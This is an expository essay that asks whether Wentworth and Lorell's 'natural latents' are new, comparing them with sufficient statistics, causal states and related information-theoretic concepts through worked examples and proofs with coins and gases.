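# Are natural latents new? A comparison with sufficient statistics, exchangeability, common information and conditional independence

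## Natural latents and the claim that they are new

A natural latent is a random variable that accounts for all the statistical dependence between two or more observed variables, and that an observer can work out from any one of them alone. The standard example is the temperature of a gas. Two distant chunks of gas in a container share a temperature, which is why readings from one chunk help to predict readings from the other, and careful measurement of either chunk is enough to find it. John Wentworth and David Lorell, who publish most of their work on the web forum LessWrong, introduced the term in December 2023 and have since proved several theorems about it. Suppose two observers make the same predictions but describe the world with different hidden variables. Wentworth and Lorell wanted to know when one observer can be sure of expressing his variables in terms of the other's.

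Statisticians have long asked how far they can compress a data set without losing information about an unknown quantity, and since the 1970s information theorists have looked for ways to isolate what two random variables share. Natural latents are similar enough to both lines of work that a reader who knows them may wonder what Wentworth and Lorell have added. Their answer is mainly that their theorems still hold, with a bounded error, when a variable only approximately meets the conditions for a natural latent.

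### Measuring dependence in bits

A faulty mint can supply the examples. It strikes coins in pairs. In half of the pairs both coins land heads nine times in ten; in the other half both land tails nine times in ten. Someone draws a pair at random, without knowing its kind, and tosses each coin once. Write X1 and X2 for the two results and Λ for the kind of pair. X1 and X2 are the observables. Λ is a *latent variable*, or latent for short: a further random variable that a model includes to account for the ones people observe. Formally, a latent amounts to a rule for its probabilities given the observables:

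P[Λ = λ | X1 = x1, X2 = x2]

For instance, after two heads, the probability that the pair leans towards heads is 0.81/0.82, or about 99%. Two people can agree on every probability for the coins and still choose different rules of this kind, and therefore different latents.

*Entropy* measures uncertainty in bits:

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log2 p(x)

An observer who does not know the kind of pair considers heads and tails equally likely for each coin, so H(X1) is 1 bit. The conditional entropy H(X1|Λ) is the average uncertainty that remains after the observer learns Λ, which is 0.47 bits here. It would be zero only if Λ determined the result of the toss.

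*Mutual information* is the amount by which knowledge of one variable reduces uncertainty about another:

I(X1;X2) = H(X1) + H(X2) − H(X1,X2)

The two coins match 82% of the time, and the formula gives 0.32 bits of mutual information. It would be zero for two coins from an honest mint and one bit for two fair coins that always matched.

*Kullback–Leibler divergence* compares two probability distributions over the same outcomes:

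D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log2 [P(x)/Q(x)]

The divergence of P from Q is the average penalty, in bits, for relying on Q when P is true, and it is zero only when the two agree. If P is the true distribution of the two tosses and Q treats the coins as fair and independent, the divergence is again 0.32 bits. The two values match because mutual information is the divergence of the true joint distribution from the one that assumes independence.

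*Conditional independence* of X1 and X2 given Λ means that their probabilities multiply once Λ is fixed:

P[X1,X2|Λ] = P[X1|Λ] P[X2|Λ]

In a pair that leans towards heads, two heads come up with probability 0.9 × 0.9, and the same multiplication works for every other outcome. *Conditional mutual information* measures any departure from this rule:

I(X1;X2|Λ) = H(X1|Λ) + H(X2|Λ) − H(X1,X2|Λ)

For the coins it is zero. Someone who already knows the kind of pair learns nothing about the second toss from the first.

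### Mediation and redundancy

The first condition on a natural latent is just this conditional independence. A latent satisfies mediation, and is a mediator, if the observables are independent given it. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, allow an error ε and require

D(P[Λ,X1,...,Xn] ‖ P[Λ] P[X1|Λ] ··· P[Xn|Λ]) ≤ ε

which for two observables comes to I(X1;X2|Λ) ≤ ε. Mediators are cheap. X1 is itself a mediator between X1 and X2, since a person who knows X1 has nothing left to learn about it, and so is a complete record of both tosses.

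The redundancy condition rules out that sort of padding. Its deterministic form requires the latent to be a function of each observable alone, and its approximate form requires H(Λ|Xi) ≤ ε for every i. Wentworth and Lorell call a latent that meets this condition a redund. A natural latent is both a mediator and a redund, exactly or to within a stated error. *Stability of Natural Latents in Information Theoretic Terms* describes a mediator as containing essentially all the information that two sets of data have in common, and a redund as containing essentially no other information.

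In the gas example, let X1 and X2 be the positions and velocities of the molecules in two well-separated chunks of a gas at equilibrium in a fixed container. An observer can estimate the temperature very precisely from either chunk, and given the temperature, the molecules in one chunk carry almost no information about those in the other. Temperature therefore approximately passes both the redundancy and mediation tests. A variable that records only whether the gas is above 50°C passes the redundancy test but is a poor mediator, because it leaves most of the agreement between the chunks unexplained. The full history of all the gas in between can mediate between the chunks, but it fails the redundancy test because nobody could reconstruct it from one of them. Wentworth and Lorell offer the gas as intuition. They don't calculate ε for it, and they justify the independence of the chunks by appealing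 to chaos in the molecular motion.

The mint's coins do less well because, although the kind of pair is a perfect mediator, one toss leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty about the kind, out of an initial 1 bit. Suppose instead that the mint made all its coins fair and stamped the same random letter, A or B, on both coins of a pair. If each observable includes both the letter and the toss, the letter is an exact natural latent, because either coin shows it and nothing else connects the two coins.

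The stochastic form of redundancy is a weaker condition. It allows Λ to stay uncertain after an observer has seen X1, as long as X2 would add no information about Λ. The errors are I(Λ;X2|X1) and I(Λ;X1|X2). For the original, bent coins, each error is 0.21 bits, compared with 0.47 bits under the deterministic form. The difference of 0.26 bits is the uncertainty about Λ that remains after both tosses, which only the deterministic form counts as error.

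A comment under *Stochastic Natural Latent Implies Deterministic Natural* gives the example of temperature, which affects whether a mirror fogs up and whether a person has goose pimples. If someone who has seen the mirror learns almost nothing more about the temperature from the skin, and vice versa, the temperature can satisfy the stochastic form even though neither observation determines it. As Wentworth and Lorell (2025) point out in *Natural Latents*, exact redundancy forces the two observables to imply the same probabilities for the latent whenever they occur together. The example therefore demands more than it appears to, because fog and goose pimples would always have to change together.

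The same paper contains a simpler case where the two forms differ. Appending an unrelated coin flip to any natural latent adds no error under the stochastic test, but adds one bit of error under the deterministic test.

With many observables a still weaker condition is available, leave-one-out redundancy:

I(Λ; Xi | all the other observables) ≤ ε for every i

For two observables, this condition coincides with the stochastic form. For a thousand rolls of a die of unknown bias, it is much weaker than a condition on each roll alone, since any 999 rolls give nearly the same estimate of the bias, while a single roll gives hardly any information about it. The September 2025 paper still uses the die example, with the same wording about 999 rolls, although its formal definition now requires each observable to determine the latent on its own. Wentworth and Lorell go on to recommend grouping the rolls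 into two batches of 500 for the sake of their error bounds. This grouping also removes the mismatch, at least for a rounded value of the bias.

### How the definition changed

Any comparison with older work has to specify which form it concerns, because Wentworth and Lorell have not kept to one.

| Text | Form of redundancy | Further assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Post of December 2023 | Stochastic for two observables, leave-one-out for more, under the name "insensitivity" | Resampling of the latent from the observables |
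| ILIAD paper, dated 17 March 2025 | Leave-one-out | "Independent latents" |
| Paper of 5 September 2025 | Deterministic | None of this kind |

The further assumption in the first two texts deals with the possibility that the two latents the theorems compare might be dependent even given the observables. For example, one latent could hold an encrypted copy of a toss and the other could hold the key. Resampling removes this dependence by drawing one latent afresh from its distribution given the observables. The independent-latents condition assumes that the dependence is absent. It cannot arise if one of the latents is a function of the observables, which is one attraction of the deterministic form.

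Between the first post and the papers, Wentworth and Lorell tried stronger conditions. *Calculating Natural Latents via Resampling* has a stronger redundancy condition than the earlier posts, and *(Approximately) Deterministic Natural Latents* (johnswentworth, 2024), posted on 21 July 2024, turned to the deterministic version. The paper for the proceedings of ILIAD, a conference on theoretical AI alignment, nevertheless kept the weaker form. In the post that announced its successor, also titled *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell call the ILIAD version "mediocre" because, they say, its stochastic latents gave a less satisfying guarantee and put a caveat on everything. They had kept stochastic latents for generality, but changed course once they believed they had proved that whenever an approximate stochastic natural latent exists, an approximate deterministic one does too.

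That proof contained a fatal flaw, according to an update to the announcement. The September theorems do not depend on the proof, since they assume the deterministic form. But the flaw made it unclear again how many cases the narrower definition leaves out. The authors have since announced a new proof.

### What the authors claim, and a remark from 2026

In a December 2023 post, Wentworth and Lorell wrote that the new framework "handles approximation well, which was a major piece missing previously". In context, they were comparing it with their own earlier work on natural abstraction, the idea that many different observers of one world will settle on the same high-level concepts. They were not claiming to fill a gap in information theory, and an appendix to the post borrows the term "minimal sufficient statistic" from statistics.

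The abstract of September 2025 says that the theorems are "robust to approximation error" in the natural latent conditions and that this is crucial for practical application. The claim also appears in the body of the ILIAD paper, but not in its abstract. As worded, it covers errors in mediation and redundancy, but not errors in the assumption that both observers make the same predictions. A reply to a reader under the forum copy of *Natural Latents* concedes that the theorems "aren't always robust" to errors in that assumption.

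Wentworth and Lorell are more reserved, or at least less specific, about the rest of their material. They expect readers to know mediation already. They call redundancy "probably less familiar, especially the definition used here", but do not call it new. They are bolder in their conclusion, where they credit the natural latent conditions with offering "any mathematical foothold at all" on the problem of when concepts carry over from one observer to another. The paper has five references: Quine on theories that make the same predictions, Pearl's textbook on causality, and three works on neural networks. None concerns sufficient statistics or common information. The references show which literature Wentworth and Lorell chose to engage with, but not whether earlier work already contained their results.

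A different assessment came from the same community in 2026. *Introduction Gaussian Natural Latents*, the first in a series of LessWrong posts on normally distributed variables, says that information theory had "exactly characterized" the natural latent conditions 50 years earlier, and that most of the work for the series was recognising that someone had already done the hard part. The next post, *Two Classical Answers to What Do Two Variables Share*, traces the two conditions to papers by Gács and Körner (1973) and by Wyner (1975).

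This remark is about the conditions, while Wentworth and Lorell emphasize the errors, so it does not flatly contradict them. The series also treats the errors as very important. *Approximate Natural Latents Have Exact Prices* calls exact natural latents "measure-zero objects", meaning that a distribution without special structure has essentially no chance of having an interesting one. Its introduction also claims to have found a link between Wyner's problem and the trade-off between the two errors that, as far as its author could tell, nobody had noticed. The author therefore treats the conditions as old but some facts about their approximate versions as new.

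### Four things that could be new

The definition of a natural latent is the first thing that could be new. Mediation by itself is standard, so the new part would be the requirement that a single variable be both mediator and redund. That requirement is old if an earlier author imposed an equivalent one under any name. A precedent for the version with stochastic redundancy is not automatically a precedent for the deterministic version.

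The exact theorems are the statements with every error set to zero. The main one is that any mediator determines any redund. Whether these theorems are new is a separate question from whether the definition is new, because people can prove new theorems about an old definition. But a theorem that follows from an earlier one by a change of vocabulary is a restatement, even if the new vocabulary is useful.

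The claim that natural latents are new rests most heavily on the error bounds. Suppose the mint puts the wrong letter on one coin in a thousand. The letter is then no longer an exact natural latent, so an exact theorem does not apply to it. The conclusion might fail by a thousandth of a bit or it might fail completely, and only a bound can settle which. To show that such a bound is old, a critic has to produce an earlier result that controls the same quantity at least as tightly. An old version of the exact theorem is not enough. But when a proof consists of inequalities between entropies, small errors in the premises often carry through directly to the conclusion, and anyone who had the exact proof in that form also had the bound. *Stability of Natural Latents in Information Theoretic Terms* derives the central theorem in this way, from the definition of conditional mutual information and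 standard inequalities.

The novelty could also lie in how natural latents are used. *Why Care About Natural Latents?* gives an example in which Alice models a list of numbers as independent rolls of one biased die, while Bob models the same numbers with a large, complicated neural network. Their predictions agree. Alice wants to know, before looking inside Bob's model, whether it must contain some counterpart to the die's bias. She could ask this using only classical tools, but whoever first asked it would deserve credit even if every theorem in the answer dated from the 1970s.

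## The theorems and their proof

Nearly everything that Wentworth and Lorell prove about natural latents follows from Theorem 1 of the September 2025 paper. The theorem concerns two latents over the same observables, a mediator Λ and a redund Λ', which may come from different people's models. It shows that the mediator determines the redund, so anyone who knows Λ can work out Λ'. In the gas example, someone who knows the temperature (a mediator) knows whether the gas is above 50°C (a redund). The theorem implies that every other mediator also determines whether the gas is above 50°C, even if it looks nothing like a temperature.

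Wentworth and Lorell compare the mediator to a pipe between X1 and X2. Any information the two observables share has to pass through the pipe. An observer can find Λ' at either end, so Λ' must have passed through, and an observer who sees only the pipe can find it too.

For two observables, the version with errors is

H(Λ'|Λ) ≤ I(X1;X2|Λ) + H(Λ'|X1) + H(Λ'|X2)

The left side is the uncertainty about the redund that remains for someone who knows the mediator. The right side adds the mediation error of Λ to the two redundancy errors of Λ'. Wentworth and Lorell write the bound as ε_med + 2ε_red, where ε_red bounds each redundancy error.

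### The proof for two observables

Wentworth and Lorell prove the theorem by manipulating diagrams of Bayesian networks. The LessWrong post that recasts it in information-theoretic terms gets there faster, with what amounts to three lines:

H(Λ'|Λ) ≤ H(Λ'|X1) + I(Λ';X1|Λ)

I(Λ';X1|Λ) ≤ I(X1;X2|Λ) + H(Λ'|X2)

H(Λ'|Λ) ≤ H(Λ'|X1) + I(X1;X2|Λ) + H(Λ'|X2)

The opening line starts with H(Λ'|Λ), the uncertainty about Λ' given Λ. By the definition of conditional mutual information, also learning X1 reduces this uncertainty by I(Λ';X1|Λ), leaving H(Λ'|Λ,X1). That is at most H(Λ'|X1), because knowing Λ as well as X1 never increases uncertainty on average.

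The next line limits how much she could have learned from X1. Mutual information is symmetric, so I(Λ';X1|Λ) is also the amount she would learn about X1 from Λ'. She would learn at least as much from the pair (X2, Λ'). If she receives X2 first, she learns I(X1;X2|Λ) about X1, which is the mediation error. Λ' then adds at most H(Λ'|X2), since a variable can't provide more information than she lacks about it. The last line substitutes this limit into the first inequality.

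If all three errors are zero, H(Λ'|Λ) is zero and the exact theorem follows, so one proof covers both the exact and approximate theorems. X1 and X2 can also stand for any two non-overlapping groups of observables. According to the post, almost the same steps work for individual strings of data, with Kolmogorov complexity (the length of the shortest program that prints a string) in place of entropy.

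If the mint stamps the wrong letter on one coin in a thousand, and the mistakes are independent, each coin leaves 0.0114 bits of uncertainty about the intended letter. The bound then implies that any exact mediator leaves at most 0.023 bits. The first coin is itself an exact mediator and leaves 0.0114 bits, so no valid bound in this case could be less than half as large.

A small conditional entropy H(Λ'|Λ) is a slightly unusual way to say that Λ almost determines Λ'. In a footnote to his July 2024 post on deterministic natural latents, johnswentworth leaves open whether it implies that some function of Λ equals Λ' with high probability. It does, because if H(Λ'|Λ) = h bits, a person who always guesses the most likely value of Λ' given Λ is wrong with probability at most 0.69h. This bound holds because the entropy of a variable is at least −log2 p, where p is the probability of its most likely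 value, and −log2 p is at least (1 − p)/0.69. The converse fails for variables with many possible values. If the guess is wrong only once in a thousand cases, but in those cases Λ' is a random string of 10,000 bits, the conditional entropy is still about ten bits.

### Minimality, maximality and uniqueness

A natural latent is both a mediator and a redund, so the theorem applies to it twice. Let Λ be a natural latent with mediation error ε_med and redundancy errors of at most ε_red.

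Take any other mediator M, with error ε_M. Since Λ is a redund,

H(Λ|M) ≤ ε_M + 2ε_red

Every mediator therefore determines the natural latent, at least approximately. Wentworth and Lorell call this minimality among mediators. For example, the full history of the gas between two chunks contains far more information than the temperature, but if it mediates between the chunks, it has to determine the temperature.

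Now take any redund R, with redundancy errors of at most ε_R. Since Λ is a mediator,

H(R|Λ) ≤ ε_med + 2ε_R

The natural latent is the largest redund, in the sense that it determines every other redund. If an observer could work something out from either chunk of gas alone, she could also work it out from the temperature.

If two latents are both exactly natural, each determines the other, so they are the same variable under different labels, like a temperature in Celsius and in Fahrenheit. If all their errors are at most ε, each leaves at most 3ε bits of uncertainty about the other.

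None of these corollaries guarantees that a natural latent exists. Wentworth and Lorell give the example of two flips of a coin with unknown bias. The bias mediates between the flips, but two flips are too few to identify it, and no other latent comes close to satisfying both conditions. A largest redund can exist even when a natural latent does not. For the mint's bent coins, every combination of heads and tails can occur, so only a constant satisfies exact redundancy in the deterministic form. That constant is the largest redund, and it explains none of the 0.32 bits that the coins share.

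### Two batches of coin flips

Wentworth and Lorell calculate the errors for one example. Carol has a coin and considers every bias from 0 to 1 equally likely. She flips it 1,000 times and takes the median, which is heads if more than half the flips are heads. (Their script also counts an exact tie as heads.) Then she flips the coin another 1,000 times. X1 and X2 are the two batches, Λ is the bias and Λ' is the median of the first batch.

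The bias is an exact mediator, because the flips are independent given the bias. The first batch determines its own median, so H(Λ'|X1) is also zero. The only error comes from inferring the first batch's median from the second batch. If the second batch has 600 heads, the first almost certainly has a majority of heads too. If it has 520, about 0.7 bits of uncertainty remain, and if it has 500, about 1 bit remains.

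A uniform prior makes every number of heads from 0 to 1,000 equally likely. Wentworth and Lorell's script computes an average uncertainty of 0.058 bits over all 1,001² pairs of counts. They check this with a rough estimate. A thousand flips determine the bias to within about 0.03, so the median is seriously in doubt only if the bias lies in a band about 0.06 wide around one half. Inside the band the uncertainty is about one bit, which gives an average of about 0.06 bits.

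With ε_med = 0 and ε_red = 0.058, the formula ε_med + 2ε_red gives an upper bound of about 0.12 bits. Wentworth and Lorell leave it to the reader to improve this to 0.058. The inequality with three separate errors gives 0.058 directly, because one of the two redundancy errors is zero. The true value of H(Λ'|Λ) is lower still, about 0.041 bits, because knowing the exact bias is better than estimating it from 1,000 flips.

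The example illustrates Theorem 1, but it does not contain a natural latent in any useful sense. The two batches share almost 4 bits of information, because each gives a fairly precise estimate of the bias. The median accounts for at most one of those bits, leaving a mediation error of nearly 3 bits.

### The stochastic version

The texts of December 2023 and March 2025 prove a different theorem. They require only the stochastic form of redundancy, so Λ' can be partly random. No one can expect Λ to determine the random part, and the conclusion is weaker too. Once someone knows Λ, Λ' gives no further information about the observables:

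I(Λ'; X1,X2|Λ) = 0

Wentworth and Lorell named this result "Mediator Bottlenecks Redund". It also assumes that the observables mediate between the two latents, meaning I(Λ;Λ'|X1,X2) = 0.

An example with exclusive-or shows what goes wrong without it. The exclusive-or of two bits is 0 if they agree and 1 if they differ. Let X1 and X2 be independent tosses of fair coins, written as 0 and 1, and let Λ be a third fair bit, independent of both. Λ is an exact mediator, since the tosses are independent whether or not Λ is known. Let Λ' be the exclusive-or of X1 and Λ. If Λ is unknown, Λ' is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever the tosses were, so neither toss carries any information about Λ', and it passes the stochastic redundancy test with zero error. But someone who knows both Λ and Λ' can recover X1 exactly, so Λ' adds one bit of information about the observables to what Λ provides, when it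 was supposed to add none.

The extra assumption excludes this example, because anyone who knows the tosses can compute either latent from the other. Resampling Λ' from the observables makes the assumption true, because the new latent depends on Λ only through the observables. The new latent has the same joint distribution with the observables as the old one, so its mediation and redundancy errors don't change. In the example, the new Λ' is another fair bit, independent of Λ, and the two together reveal nothing about the tosses. The guarantee covers only the new latent, and the original Λ' combined with Λ still reveals X1.

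The approximate version has a similar proof to Theorem 1, with mutual information in place of some of the entropies. For two observables it gives

I(Λ'; X1,X2|Λ) ≤ I(X1;X2|Λ) + I(Λ';X2|X1) + I(Λ';X1|X2) + 2 I(Λ;Λ'|X1,X2)

The March 2025 paper's formula is 2(ε1 + ε2 + ε3), where ε1, ε2 and ε3 are the errors in its three assumptions. The version with separate terms is never worse, and is better when the mediation error is above zero. Both formulas give 0.12 bits for the coin example, because redundancy is the only source of error there and both double it.

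The deterministic form makes resampling unnecessary even when there are errors, because I(Λ;Λ'|X1,X2) is at most H(Λ'|X1). The extra assumption therefore holds to within the redundancy error.

Uniqueness is also harder to prove in the stochastic version, because two natural latents can contain different irrelevant noise. Wentworth and Lorell remove the noise by putting latents into a "standard form", which replaces each value of the latent with the probabilities it implies for the observables. Values that imply the same probabilities then merge, so noise such as an unrelated coin flip drops out. In the exact case, any two resampled natural latents have the same standard form.

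Some of the randomness in a latent is useful, though. If the latent for 1,000 rolls of a die of unknown bias is the observed frequency of each face, someone who knows the frequencies and 999 of the rolls can deduce the last roll by checking which face is one short. The frequencies therefore fail even leave-one-out redundancy, and they fail mediation for the same reason. A bias drawn from the posterior (the probability distribution of the bias given the rolls) does much better. For a roughly fair die, the draw typically differs from the observed frequency of a face by about 0.01, whereas a single roll changes that frequency by only 0.001, so the noise hides the contribution of any one roll.

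When all errors are zero, an exact stochastic natural latent always leads to a deterministic one. Let F be the list of probabilities for Λ given the observables. Under exact redundancy X1 and X2 each imply this same list, so F is a function of each. Wentworth and Lorell state without proof that F is also a mediator, but the argument is short. Given F, Λ is independent of the observables, and so

I(X1;X2|F) ≤ I(X1;X2|Λ,F)

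F is also a function of X2, so conditioning on F as well as Λ can't create dependence between X1 and X2. The right side is therefore at most I(X1;X2|Λ), which is zero. When errors are allowed, the lists from X1 and X2 no longer agree exactly and this argument fails. *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* is the unsuccessful attempt from August 2025 to repair the argument, and now links to a successor dated 11 August 2026.

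### When the bound grows with the number of observables

With the deterministic form, the bound doesn't need to grow with the number of observables. If every observable alone nearly determines Λ', the proof can use any two of them and ignore the rest, because the mediation error for two observables is never greater than the error for the full set.

Leave-one-out redundancy is different, because each condition covers the loss of only one observable. If Λ is an exact mediator and Λ' has been through resampling, the corresponding proof gives

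I(Λ'; X1,...,Xn|Λ) ≤ Σ I(Λ'; Xi | all the other observables)

When each term is as large as ε, the bound is nε. An inexact mediator adds an error that can also grow with n. Wentworth and Lorell therefore call their bound for a thousand separate die rolls "quite poor" and prefer to group the rolls into two batches.

Grouping can tighten the bound a great deal. Suppose Carol flips her coin 1,000 times, and let Λ' record whether at least 500 flips are heads. One flip matters only if the other 999 contain exactly 499 heads. That happens once in a thousand cases, and the remaining flip then contributes about one bit, so each flip contributes 0.001 bits on average. Over a thousand flips the bound adds up to one bit, which is useless because Λ' contains only one bit. If Carol treats the flips as two batches of 500 instead, each batch contributes 0.041 bits and the bound is 0.08.

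The advice works less well for the bias itself, which is the latent that Wentworth and Lorell have in mind. Let Λ be the true bias of Carol's coin and let Λ' be a value drawn from the posterior distribution after 1,000 flips. Each flip contributes about 0.0007 bits, for a total of 0.72 bits. Each batch of 500 contributes half a bit, for a total of 1 bit. The quantity being bounded is about 0.5 bits, so here grouping makes the bound worse. More flips wouldn't help, because a second batch of any size doubles the data, which narrows the estimate of the bias by a factor of √2, equivalent to half a bit.

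## Sufficient statistics

Someone estimating a coin's bias from a thousand flips needs only the number of heads and can ignore the order of the flips. A *statistic* is any quantity calculated from data. The number of heads is a *sufficient* statistic for the bias because it keeps all the information about the bias that the flips contain.

Fisher (1922) introduced the term in *On the Mathematical Foundations of Theoretical Statistics*. He described the purpose of statistics as reducing data too bulky for the mind to take in, and he wanted the reduction to drop what is irrelevant and "isolate the whole of the relevant information". Similarly, a natural latent must include everything the observables share and almost nothing else. But Fisher's relevant information was about an unknown parameter, such as the bias, while a natural latent concerns the dependence between the observables.

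An insufficient statistic wastes data. Fisher's example is estimating the spread of a normally distributed population from either the average size of the deviations from the mean or the average of their squares. Both methods give the right answer for the whole population, but on a sample the first needs about 14% more observations to be as accurate as the second, which Fisher had shown to capture all the relevant information.

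### Sufficiency as a loss of zero bits

According to the online notebook *Sufficient Statistics*, Fisher had noticed the property in 1920, before he had a name for it, and Jerzy Neyman refined the concept in the 1930s. In its modern form, a statistic T of the data X is sufficient for a parameter θ if the distribution of the data given T is the same for every θ:

P[X | T, θ] = P[X | T]

If 600 of 1,000 flips are heads, every arrangement of those heads is equally likely, whatever the bias, so the arrangement is no help in estimating it. Neyman's factorisation criterion makes this easier to check. T is sufficient exactly when the probability of the data splits into two factors, one that involves θ and depends on the data only through T, and one that doesn't involve θ:

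P[X = x | θ] = g(T(x), θ) h(x)

A sequence of 1,000 flips with k heads has probability θ^k (1 − θ)^(1000 − k). This depends on the flips only through k, so the number of heads is sufficient.

*On information and sufficiency* (Kullback and Leibler, 1951) connected sufficiency with what is now called the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Any two possible biases give two distributions over the flips. Replacing the flips with a statistic never increases the divergence between these distributions, and a sufficient statistic leaves it unchanged for every pair of biases. *Information and Sufficient Sub-fields* (Ghurye, 1968) extended these results and showed that the drop in divergence equals a conditional divergence, which measures what the full data would add for someone who already knew the statistic.

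The target can also be a random variable Y. As Liese, in *φ-Divergences, Sufficiency, Bayes Sufficiency, and Deficiency*, explains, T is then sufficient if it preserves the mutual information between data and target. The amount lost is

I(X;Y) − I(T;Y) = I(X;Y|T)

Now let the data be X1 and the target X2. The loss becomes I(X1;X2|T), which is the mediation error of T. A function T of X1 is therefore a mediator exactly when it is sufficient for X2. Statisticians could already measure departures from sufficiency in the 1960s.

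X1 is trivially sufficient for X2, so sufficiency doesn't guarantee any compression. A *minimal* sufficient statistic is a function of every other sufficient statistic. James, Mahoney and Crutchfield (2017), in *Trimming the Independent Fat*, construct it by grouping all the values of X1 that lead to the same predictions about X2:

S1(x1) = P[X2 | X1 = x1]

Any sufficient statistic gives the same predictions as X1, so it determines the group, which makes S1 minimal. The LessWrong post *Generalizing Koopman-Pitman-Darmois* calls this fact the Minimal Map Theorem. Let S2 be the minimal sufficient statistic in the other direction, from X2 to X1.

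### When the two statistics coincide

An exact natural latent exists if and only if S1 and S2 determine each other. If it exists, it is the same variable as both of them, apart from the labels on its values.

To prove the first direction, suppose Λ is an exact natural latent. Then Λ = f1(X1) = f2(X2), and X1 and X2 are independent given Λ. Since Λ is a mediator and a function of X1, it is sufficient for X2. It is also minimal. Any function T of X1 that is sufficient for X2 gives the same probabilities for X2 as X1 does, and so the same probabilities for Λ = f2(X2). Since X1 determines Λ, T must as well. Λ is therefore a function of every sufficient statistic of X1, which makes it equivalent to S1. By the same argument with X1 and X2 swapped, Λ is also equivalent to S2.

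For the converse, suppose S1 and S2 determine each other. S1 is a function of X1 by construction. It is also a function of X2, because X2 determines S2 and S2 determines S1. S1 is a mediator because it is sufficient for X2, so it meets both conditions for a natural latent.

Wentworth and Lorell describe the same situation without mentioning sufficient statistics. They say an exact natural latent exists if and only if the observables are independent given the value of a "deterministic constraint" between them, f1(X1) = f2(X2).

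James and colleagues prove that I(S1;S2) = I(X1;X2), so replacing both observables with their minimal sufficient statistics loses none of the mutual information, even when S1 and S2 are different variables. It follows that an exact natural latent exists if and only if H(S1) = I(X1;X2). For the mint's fair coins with matching letters, S1 is the letter, which has one bit of entropy, and the coins share one bit of information, so an exact natural latent exists. For the bent coins, S1 is the toss itself, since a head implies an 82% chance of heads on the other coin and a tail only 18%. S1 then has one bit of entropy, but the coins share only 0.32 bits of information, so they have no exact natural latent.

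But minimal sufficiency gives only part of Theorem 1. By definition, S1 is a function of every other sufficient statistic of X1. Theorem 1 makes a natural latent a function of every mediator, including those that can't be calculated from either observable, but S1 need not be. For instance, the kind of pair is a mediator between the bent coins, but it doesn't determine the first toss.

The stronger conclusion depends on the second observable, because the proof of Theorem 1 requires X2, as well as X1, to determine the latent. The proof is short, but it adds to the theory of minimal sufficient statistics, even if it has precedents elsewhere.

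### Causal states

The construction of S1 has a long history in *computational mechanics*, a theory of patterns in random processes that James Crutchfield and others have developed since the late 1980s. Two pasts of a process belong to the same *causal state* if they give the same probabilities for every possible future, so the causal state is S1 with the past as X1 and the future as X2. In *Computational Mechanics* (1999), Shalizi and Crutchfield proved that the past and future are independent given the causal state, that causal states are sufficient for predicting the future, and that no other set of equally good predictors is as small.

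Reversing time gives S2, which groups futures by what they imply about the past. A natural latent between past and future exists only if the forward and reverse states coincide, and often they don't. For example, a machine might print 0s and 1s, always printing a 1 after a 0 and printing either digit with equal probability after a 1. The forward state is the last digit and the reverse state is the next one. The past always identifies the forward state, but the future does so only when the next digit is 0, which means the last digit was 1. If the next digit is 1, the last digit could have been either. The forward state has 0.92 bits of entropy, while the past and future share only 0.25 bits.

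Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, a LessWrong contributor, has called natural latents generalisations of Crutchfield's causal states. Their setting is more general, because natural latents need no order in time and can involve any number of observables. He proposed grouping joint outcomes that give the same predictions for each observable from all the others. With two observables, this produces the pair (S1, S2), which is always a mediator but is a natural latent only when S1 and S2 coincide. Oldenziel noted that for a generic distribution the groups reproduce the observables, and the redundancy condition fails. A causal state is therefore not automatically a natural latent, since causal states exist for every distribution and exact natural latents usually don't.

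### The number of heads

A statistic can be sufficient for a parameter and still be a bad natural latent. Suppose Carol treats each of her 1,000 flips as a separate observable. The number of heads is a minimal sufficient statistic for the bias. But, as with the frequencies of a die's faces, anyone who knows the count and 999 of the flips can deduce the last one, so the leave-one-out error is the whole uncertainty about that flip:

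I(count; Xi | other flips) = H(Xi | other flips)

If k of the other 999 flips are heads, the remaining flip is heads with probability (k + 1)/1001. Averaging the entropy over all 1,000 values of k, which are equally likely under Carol's uniform prior, gives an error of 0.722 bits. More flips would barely reduce the error, which approaches 0.721 bits, the average entropy of a flip when the bias is known. The count is also a poor mediator, with an error of about 4.9 bits over all 1,000 flips.

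A bias drawn from the posterior does far better, at the 0.0007 bits per flip mentioned earlier. Because the draw has the same joint distribution with the flips as the true bias, its leave-one-out error is the entropy of a flip given the other 999, minus the entropy of a flip given the bias:

0.72207 − 0.72135 = 0.00072 bits

This is about a thousandth of the error for the count, and the draw is also an exact mediator. It has to be a draw rather than the posterior distribution itself, because the posterior is different for every count. Anyone who knows it exactly can recover the count, and with it the missing flip.

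Energy and temperature are a similar pair of variables in physics. *Sufficient Statistics* lists a 1962 paper in which Benoit Mandelbrot treated extensive quantities, such as energy, as sufficient statistics for the corresponding intensive ones, such as temperature. In an ideal gas, the total energy is like the number of heads, because someone who also knows the energy of every molecule but one can work out the last. Temperature is like the bias. Temperature, the standard example of a natural latent, therefore appeared in the literature on sufficiency about 60 years before natural latents were introduced, but as the parameter rather than the statistic.

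The same distinction helps with a remark that Wentworth and Lorell make about the standard form of a latent. In the appendix to their December 2023 post, they say that in statistical jargon "the likelihood function is always a minimal sufficient statistic". The likelihood function usually gives the probability of the observed data under each value of the parameter. For Carol's flips it is equivalent to the count, so it has the same error of 0.72 bits. Wentworth and Lorell reverse the roles of data and parameter, so their standard form is the minimal sufficient statistic of the latent for the observables. It simplifies a latent that someone already has and doesn't turn the flips into a natural latent.

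### Approximate sufficiency

Carol's flips have no exact natural latent even if she divides them into two batches of 1,000. Each batch's minimal sufficient statistic for the other is its number of heads, and the two counts rarely agree. Each count has nearly 10 bits of entropy, while the batches share less than 4 bits of information.

The exact result extends to approximate natural latents in only one direction. If H(S1|S2) is small, so that S2 almost determines S1, then S1 is an approximate natural latent, with no mediation error and a largest redundancy error of H(S1|S2). But an approximate natural latent can also exist when S1 and S2 are far from determining each other. Suppose the mint adds a serial number of 100 random binary digits to each of its fair, lettered coins, and once in a million pairs accidentally stamps the same number on both. The letter is still very nearly a natural latent,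 with a mediation error below 0.0001 bits. But each serial number now leads to slightly different predictions about the other coin, so S1 and S2 have to include the serial numbers in full, and each statistic leaves about 100 bits of uncertainty about the other. Exact minimal sufficiency is therefore too sensitive to faint dependence to be useful here.

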